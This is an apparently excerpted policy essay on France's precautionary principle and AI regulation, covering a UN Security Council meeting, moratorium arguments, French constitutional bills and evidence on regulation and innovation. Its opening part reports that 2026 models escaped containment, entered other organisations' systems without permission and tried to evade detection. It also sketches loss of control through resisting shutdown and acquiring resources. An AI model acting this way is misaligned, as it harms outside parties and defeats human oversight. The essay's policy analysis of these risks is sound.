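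The 10% in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for frontier AI. The legal principle does not require a figure, but it excludes purely hypothetical risks. The danger that critics most often dismiss as hypothetical is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it.

In the summer of 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote about the incidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the review Le Grand Continent. He concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers set and are therefore a real threat. He added that the companies had already promised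 to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to assume the public knew of every incident.

Public bodies have begun to assess the evidence. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described OpenAI's part in the incidents in detail, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

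In these incidents, models broke through restrictions, and outsiders bore some of the consequences. The incidents are specific evidence of the early steps towards a loss of control, but none of them was an irreversible loss of control. That would also require a system to keep running while capable people tried to shut it down, and probably to obtain its own computing power or money. It remains uncertain how likely this is.

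The evidence in *Pfizer* had a similar gap. Nobody had yet measured how much antibiotic resistance passed from livestock to people, but the court still upheld the ban. By that standard, loss of control is now more than conjecture. The comparison with *Stop THT* is less favourable, because researchers there had statistics on actual cases of childhood leukaemia, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

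The 2026 incidents therefore justify independent assessment and measures such as stronger containment during tests, compulsory reporting and outside inspection. They are weaker grounds for a worldwide ban on development, which would have to be proportionate and would have enormous costs. A ban needs further evidence, either that irreversible harm is fairly likely or that milder measures would fail. The incidents give some support to the second claim, since the developers' own barriers failed.

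### France and the Security Council

France held the rotating presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and used it to convene a high-level meeting on 23 September, chaired by Barrot. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The speakers France invited as experts were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

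Barrot told the UN Security Council that AI capabilities must not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He urged states to write common rules within the United Nations, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. France also argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

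Barrot's reasoning is precautionary, although he justified the meeting by the gravity of the threat and did not cite Article 5. Like that article, his proposals call for assessment and protective measures. He also demanded that understanding keep pace with development, which would mean slowing development if understanding lagged behind. But he did not ask for a moratorium, and a country could follow his proposals while continuing to train frontier models.

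Bengio went further and asked for independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and licences for the most advanced systems. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bengio also told the Council that AI companies themselves admit the risks could be catastrophic. Licensing would regulate frontier models much as European law regulates medicines.

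Altman came close to the same position. He said that companies should not build systems unless they can offer strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong version of the principle does, but Altman asked for strong evidence rather than proof of harmlessness. Without a law, each company would decide for itself whether its evidence was strong enough.

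Amodei offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic with the kind of access food inspectors have, and wanted development to leave time for testing. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who would appoint the evaluators, what they could see or who could enforce their findings.

The United States opposed the direction of the meeting. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, and warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Both countries can veto Council resolutions, so binding rules from the Council are unlikely for now. Barrot described the meeting as the first step in an effort that would take time.

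### Objections to a moratorium

The case for a pause by one country depends on what others, including the United States, are likely to do. In the last row of the table, a rival deploys the dangerous system anyway, so a cautious country suffers the harm and loses part of the benefit. Waiting is then worth −4.6, while deploying at once is worth 0. Waiting remains better as long as the chance that the rival causes the harm is below 54%.

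Bengio rejected competition as an excuse, telling the Council that "la course n'est pas une loi de la nature" (the race is not a law of nature) and that it results from companies' choices. Altman lent this some support by saying that OpenAI had slowed down some of its work before and could do so again. But one company's willingness to slow down does not bind its competitors, and governments have their own military reasons to continue.

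Pause IA accepts that a country regulating alone would face a security problem if its neighbours carried on. But it argues that a worldwide agreement is not yet essential, because a pause in the United States, or even just in California, would stop the leading developers while China and everyone else were far behind. This argument holds only if that lead lasts longer than the pause. It also implies that France could do little alone, since a French pause would not stop the developers that worry Pause IA most.

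The philosopher Daniel Innerarity objects that a moratorium favours those who are already ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pause IA cites as a precedent, illustrates the problem. It barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the five that had tested them before 1967 kept theirs and promised only to negotiate on disarmament.

How far Innerarity's objection applies to AI depends on what a moratorium forbids. If nobody may train a large new model, today's leaders keep the best products and their challengers can no longer catch up. If the rule sets a ceiling on capability, the leaders have to stop first and others can close the gap. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes the second kind of moratorium, because it targets systems more capable than any that companies now sell. The leaders would still keep their engineers, chips and research, so the objection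 would be weaker but would still apply.

Rules milder than a moratorium can also protect incumbents. Altman told the Council that common standards must not entrench established companies, although OpenAI is one of them and was helping to propose the standards. Pause IA worries that companies will gain influence over their regulators and get a pause lifted too early. For France, the question is also an industrial one. FrenchWeb observes that none of the invited experts represented a European company that builds comparable models.

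Some French critics complain instead that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and the surveillance of workers. The choice of speakers in New York gives them some reason for concern, because three of the four ran AI companies and none represented workers or people affected by unfair algorithmic decisions.

Recent changes to the AI Act also fit this argument, since EU lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment but not the duties on models with systemic risk. However, their stated reasons for the delay were unrelated to fear of catastrophe.

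The complaint is a good argument about priorities, but it does not make loss of control less likely. Prevention applies to established harms such as discrimination in hiring, and precaution to uncertain ones such as loss of control. Governments can pursue both, sometimes with the same measure. An inspector with real access to a company's models could test them for bias and for attempts to escape their restrictions.

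## The case against precaution in AI policy, and the replies

French politicians and officials blamed the principe de précaution for holding back research long before anyone connected it with AI. Critics of AI regulation have since made many of the same complaints, usually without naming the principle. Some apply to Article 5, but others apply only to the strong version of the principle, which demands proof of safety in advance.

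### French criticism from 2008 to 2014

In its January 2008 report, a commission on economic growth chaired by the economist Jacques Attali, with Emmanuel Macron as deputy general rapporteur, objected to the principle's place in the constitution. Michoux, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026), in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à remplacer le principe de précaution*, quote its warning that the reference to precaution created legal uncertainty and "risque d'inhiber la recherche fondamentale ou appliquée" (risks inhibiting basic or applied research). They also quote the industrialist Louis Gallois, whose November 2012 report on competitiveness criticised a broad, "sinon abusive" (if not abusive), interpretation of the principle. Meeting the commission's objection would require amending the constitution, but an amendment would do little about Gallois's, because people who misread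 the present text could misread a new one too.

Jean Bizet, a centre-right senator, nevertheless tried to correct the misreading by amendment. In December 2013 he filed a bill to make clearer that precaution is also a principle of innovation, because applying it properly depends on scientific research. Gélard (2014), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, supported the bill but defended the courts, which he thought applied the principle reasonably. In his view the public wrongly took the principle to mean giving up any project that might harm the environment. Officials then abandoned projects for fear of the political and media reaction, without commissioning the assessments that Article 5 requires.

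Gélard's report opens with a judgment that complicates his defence of the courts. In May 2014 the court of appeal in Colmar acquitted 54 people who had destroyed 70 genetically modified vine rootstocks belonging to INRA, the national institute for agricultural research. INRA was studying the vines' effect on soil biodiversity and looking for a remedy for a vine disease that had none. The court held that the minister had misjudged the risks of growing the plants in an open field without containment, and so had authorised the trial unlawfully. INRA's president replied that such a decision could paralyse the research needed to find out whether the risks were real. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, quashed the acquittals in 2015.

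The Senate passed Bizet's bill at first reading by 290 votes to 44, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, but it never became law. Gélard had conceded that the subject was hardly suited to a referendum, which the constitution requires for such bills. He hoped the debate itself would lead people to interpret the principle correctly.

Later in 2014, deputies proposed replacing "principe de précaution" in Article 5 with "principe d'innovation responsable" (principle of responsible innovation). Kemel (2014), in *Avis fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*, advised against the proposal and recommended keeping the precautionary principle in the constitution, provided that authorities applied it judiciously.

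### The bill of 26 June 2026

The latest attempt comes from 22 deputies led by Éric Michoux. They argue that precaution has become "un principe d'inaction" (a principle of inaction) and that it stops the projects of farmers, manufacturers and local authorities without offering an alternative. They want public and private actors to weigh benefits against risks and accept the consequences of their decisions.

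The bill would change a single word of Article 5, replacing "précaution" with "responsabilité". Public authorities would then apply a "principe de responsabilité", but would still have to assess the risk and take measures against it.

A prefect deciding on a data centre beside a wetland would therefore have almost the same duties as today. A judge might treat the deputies' stated reasons as a signal to give economic benefits more weight, but judges already take a project's value into account under the *Stop THT* method. The principe de précaution would also remain in Article 191 of the EU Treaty and in the Environment Code. Deputies who proposed a similar substitution made this point to reassure their colleagues, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale.

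The deputies also say that precaution replaced the idea of responsibility, but the Charter contains both. Article 4 requires everyone to contribute to repairing the damage they cause to the environment, under conditions set by law. This works well for damage that can be repaired, such as a polluted field, but much less well for irreversible damage, which is the only kind that Article 5 covers.

The deputies do not mention AI in their reasons for the bill, although one signatory, Alexandre Sabatou, co-wrote Parliament's 2024 report on AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, with Chaize and Narassiguin. The bill would have little effect on AI models in any case, because Article 5 applies to them only in relation to environmental harm and the AI Act does not depend on that article.

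The Assemblée nationale referred the bill to its laws committee, and the bill appears to have gone no further. In July 2018, deputies rejected an identical change proposed in Louwagie, Straumann and colleagues' *Amendement n° 413* (2018).

### Macron's position on AI

Since 2023 Macron has criticised early or heavy regulation of AI more than precaution itself. In November 2023 he wanted rules that were controlled and not punitive, according to an AFP report in Firstpost, *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). On 11 December, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, he told an audience in Toulouse that the new rules were "not a good idea". Brussels Signal (2023) quotes his warning that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent".

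France, Germany and Italy had meanwhile circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They wanted the AI Act to regulate applications, and proposed that developers of the models follow mandatory codes of conduct instead of binding legal rules. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had not mentioned such models (opinion article in Le Monde, 2023), so the three governments were resisting an addition to the original proposal. They partly lost the argument, because the final Act imposes duties on general-purpose models.

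Macron was still calling for speed when he hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he promised to simplify French and European rules and to build data centres the way Notre-Dame was rebuilt, with one person in charge and a firm deadline. He announced €109 billion of investment in France and complained that Europeans were "most of the time too slow". The speech does not mention the precautionary principle, and his objection to slow procedures would apply equally to permits unrelated to uncertain risks.

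Macron's emphasis changed in 2026. At the G7 summit in June, he called for countries to "mieux réguler" (better regulate) AI, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. In September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had stayed out of a call by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI that same week.

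On 9 November Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that if certain uses of AI pose a risk to children, "il faut l'interdire" (it must be banned). Taken literally, this is stricter than Article 5, since he did not require the harm to be grave or irreversible, or the ban to be provisional. According to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), companies would accept an audit and certification of their models before children could use them. This resembles the strong version of the principle, because the developer has to satisfy an examiner first. Macron added that he aimed to create a framework for innovations, not to refuse them.

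The same day, he hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on frontier AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) does not mention precaution. It affirms a "principle of responsibility and accountability", under which developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut down models under their control. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak.

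"Responsibility" therefore has two different uses in French politics. Michoux and his colleagues offer it as a replacement for precaution, while the signatories in Paris linked it to testing and safeguards against dangers including loss of control. Replacing "precaution" with "responsibility" settles little until someone specifies the duties that responsibility involves.

In June 2026, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (marketing based on fear) and said they wanted regulation to stop rivals from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, but rules with high fixed costs do favour large companies. Mistral nonetheless signed the Paris declaration with both companies in November.

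### The Aghion-Bouverot commission

The French government's commission on AI delivered its report in March 2024. Its chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, presented it to Parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment (OPECST) on 26 March. Nobody mentions the principe de précaution in the record of the hearing, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024).

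They did object to one control that applies before any harm occurs: the prior authorisation that researchers in France needed to use health data to develop treatments. The commission proposed abolishing this requirement and making researchers responsible for following the rules, with checks afterwards. Aghion said that the data protection authority, the CNIL, still relied on prior authorisation, whereas the EU's data protection law worked largely through later checks. Bouverot warned that without the change, foreign companies would develop the tools and French hospitals would have to buy them.

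This argument about timing is reasonable, but its strength depends on the kind of harm. A regulator can fine a laboratory that mishandles patient records and can stop the project, although it cannot make leaked records secret again. Later checks are less useful against a danger that nobody could contain once it arose.

Bouverot also made a precautionary argument. She said people had recognised some of the risks of social media too late and should examine those of AI at once to avoid repeating the mistake. When Sabatou asked whether the AI Act might constrain France, she answered that the law had been adopted and the task now was to apply it as simply and sensibly as possible.

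### The critique in English

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known philosophical objection, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle offers no guidance, because inaction can also cause harm and the principle therefore forbids both action and inaction. In his view, people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks.

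Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system for detecting tumours, and its doctors now miss 30 tumours a year. Early trials suggest that the system would reduce the number to 20, but it might do worse on patients unlike those in the trials and raise the number to 40. The strong version of the principle forbids the hospital to adopt the system until the uncertainty is gone. Yet nobody has shown the present method to be safe either, and keeping it may mean that ten patients a year go without an early diagnosis.

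Sunstein accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle and defended special precautions against catastrophic risks. His objection to the strong version has little force against Article 5, whose tests of evidence and proportionality let an authority compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting. For example, a hospital could use an AI system alongside its doctors and record the errors of both.

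Another American critic, Adam Thierer, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in his 2014 book of that title. On this view, people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and governments should deal with other problems as they arise. The approach suits an app that recommends restaurants, because mistakes do little harm and users can leave. It is much less suitable when harm is irreversible, because no court can order a company to undo it and the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

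Thierer's rule and Article 5 both leave most innovation alone. In practice they give different results only in a fairly small set of cases, where some evidence points to a grave danger but falls short of a compelling case. Thierer would then let the developer proceed, while Article 5 requires the authority to investigate and take interim measures.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, criticizes the AI Act. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the Act to the precautionary principle and argues that its methods suit older "big data" systems better than generative models such as those behind ChatGPT. It prefers case-by-case regulation of specific applications to general rules.

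Its diagnosis is partly right. A provider can list the foreseeable errors of a system that scores loan applications, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. But that does not justify its remedy, because unpredictability is also a reason to test a model before release. Rules confined to applications would have missed the incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke into other organisations' systems. The position that France, Germany and Italy took in 2023 has the same problem.

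AEI also overstates how strict the Act is. It describes a rigorous approval process for high-risk applications, although most providers of Annex III systems will assess those systems themselves. It counts the proposed AI Liability Directive as part of the burden, but the European Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

| Objection | Does it reach the strong version? | Does it reach Article 5? |
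|---|---|---|
| Precaution forbids both action and inaction | Yes | Hardly, because authorities must have specific evidence and choose a proportionate measure |
| It ignores the benefits of a technology | Yes | Not as the courts apply it, although they correct only manifest errors in the choice of measures |
| It stops research that would reduce the uncertainty | Yes | Sometimes, if an authority restricts an experiment, although the article itself requires assessment |
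| It makes officials abandon projects out of fear | Yes | Yes, but because of how people understand the article, not what it requires |

### Whether regulation costs Europe innovation

Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk rules affect innovation, because those for Annex III do not start until December 2027. The closest evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

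Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They estimated with a market model that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

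Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the loss of new apps matters more, since developers cannot tell beforehand which will succeed. However, the estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the GDPR. The economists also had no unaffected market to compare against, because the law affected apps sold around the world.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in young EU technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect, using American companies as a comparison group. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal size fell by 39.6%. The study covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

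*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examines French labour laws, many of which apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimated that these laws reduce innovation in the whole economy by more than 5%, but they found the loss only in incremental improvements, not in radical inventions.

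These studies are strong evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, especially among small companies. None of them tests precaution, however, because the GDPR protects personal data in almost every business and labour law deals with familiar problems at work. Their findings are most relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will bind many small providers, and least relevant to the duties on models with systemic risk, the most precautionary part of the Act. Few companies can afford to train such models, and testing is a small part of their spending.

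Europe's lag has other causes. Aghion told the parliamentary hearing that France invested a third as much in AI, in proportion to its economy, as the United States, and that it lacked the pension funds that finance American companies. His commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. He also blamed weak competition, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud services that AI developers depend on. In his 2025 speech, Macron added the fragmented single market, which leaves a new European company with a smaller home market than an American one. The AI Act cannot have caused the gap Aghion described, because it had not yet entered into force in March 2024.

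Defenders of precaution also argue that the law already requires authorities to weigh a measure's drawbacks. Precautionary measures must be proportionate, and Article 6 of the Charter for the Environment requires public policies to reconcile environmental protection with economic development. On this view, an authority that ignores a medical discovery its measure would prevent is applying the principle badly.

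The reply is legally sound but describes less well what officials do. People who fall ill after a regulator approves a product can identify themselves and complain, but people whom a delayed product would have cured usually never find out. French judges also overturn a precautionary measure only for a manifest error, so an authority can underestimate the harm caused by delay without a court correcting it.

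### The innovation principle

The innovation principle is meant to correct this bias. It would require lawmakers to consider a rule's effect on innovation whenever they legislate. The European Risk Forum, a think tank with industry backing, began promoting it in 2013, the year Bizet filed his bill in the French Senate.

The innovation principle does not have the same legal rank as precaution. Article 191 of the EU Treaty makes precaution a basis of environmental policy. The treaties contain no innovation principle, though they mention innovation as an aim of industrial and research policy. The French Charter also mentions innovation, but Article 9 says research and innovation should help preserve the environment and gives companies no right to resist a restriction.

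The European Commission held a public consultation on an innovation principle in 2025 for a possible European Innovation Act, according to Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of genetically modified crops. Inf'OGM discusses it as part of a campaign to loosen the rules on new genetic modification techniques, whose supporters want innovation to replace precaution.

The consequences of an innovation principle would depend on its wording. If it only required lawmakers to estimate the effect on innovation and publish the result, it would help keep rules proportionate, and it could have shown what the high-risk rules would cost small companies before the EU adopted them. If it required regulators to prove harm before restricting a new technology, they could only prevent proven harms and could no longer act on a plausible but uncertain danger such as loss of control.
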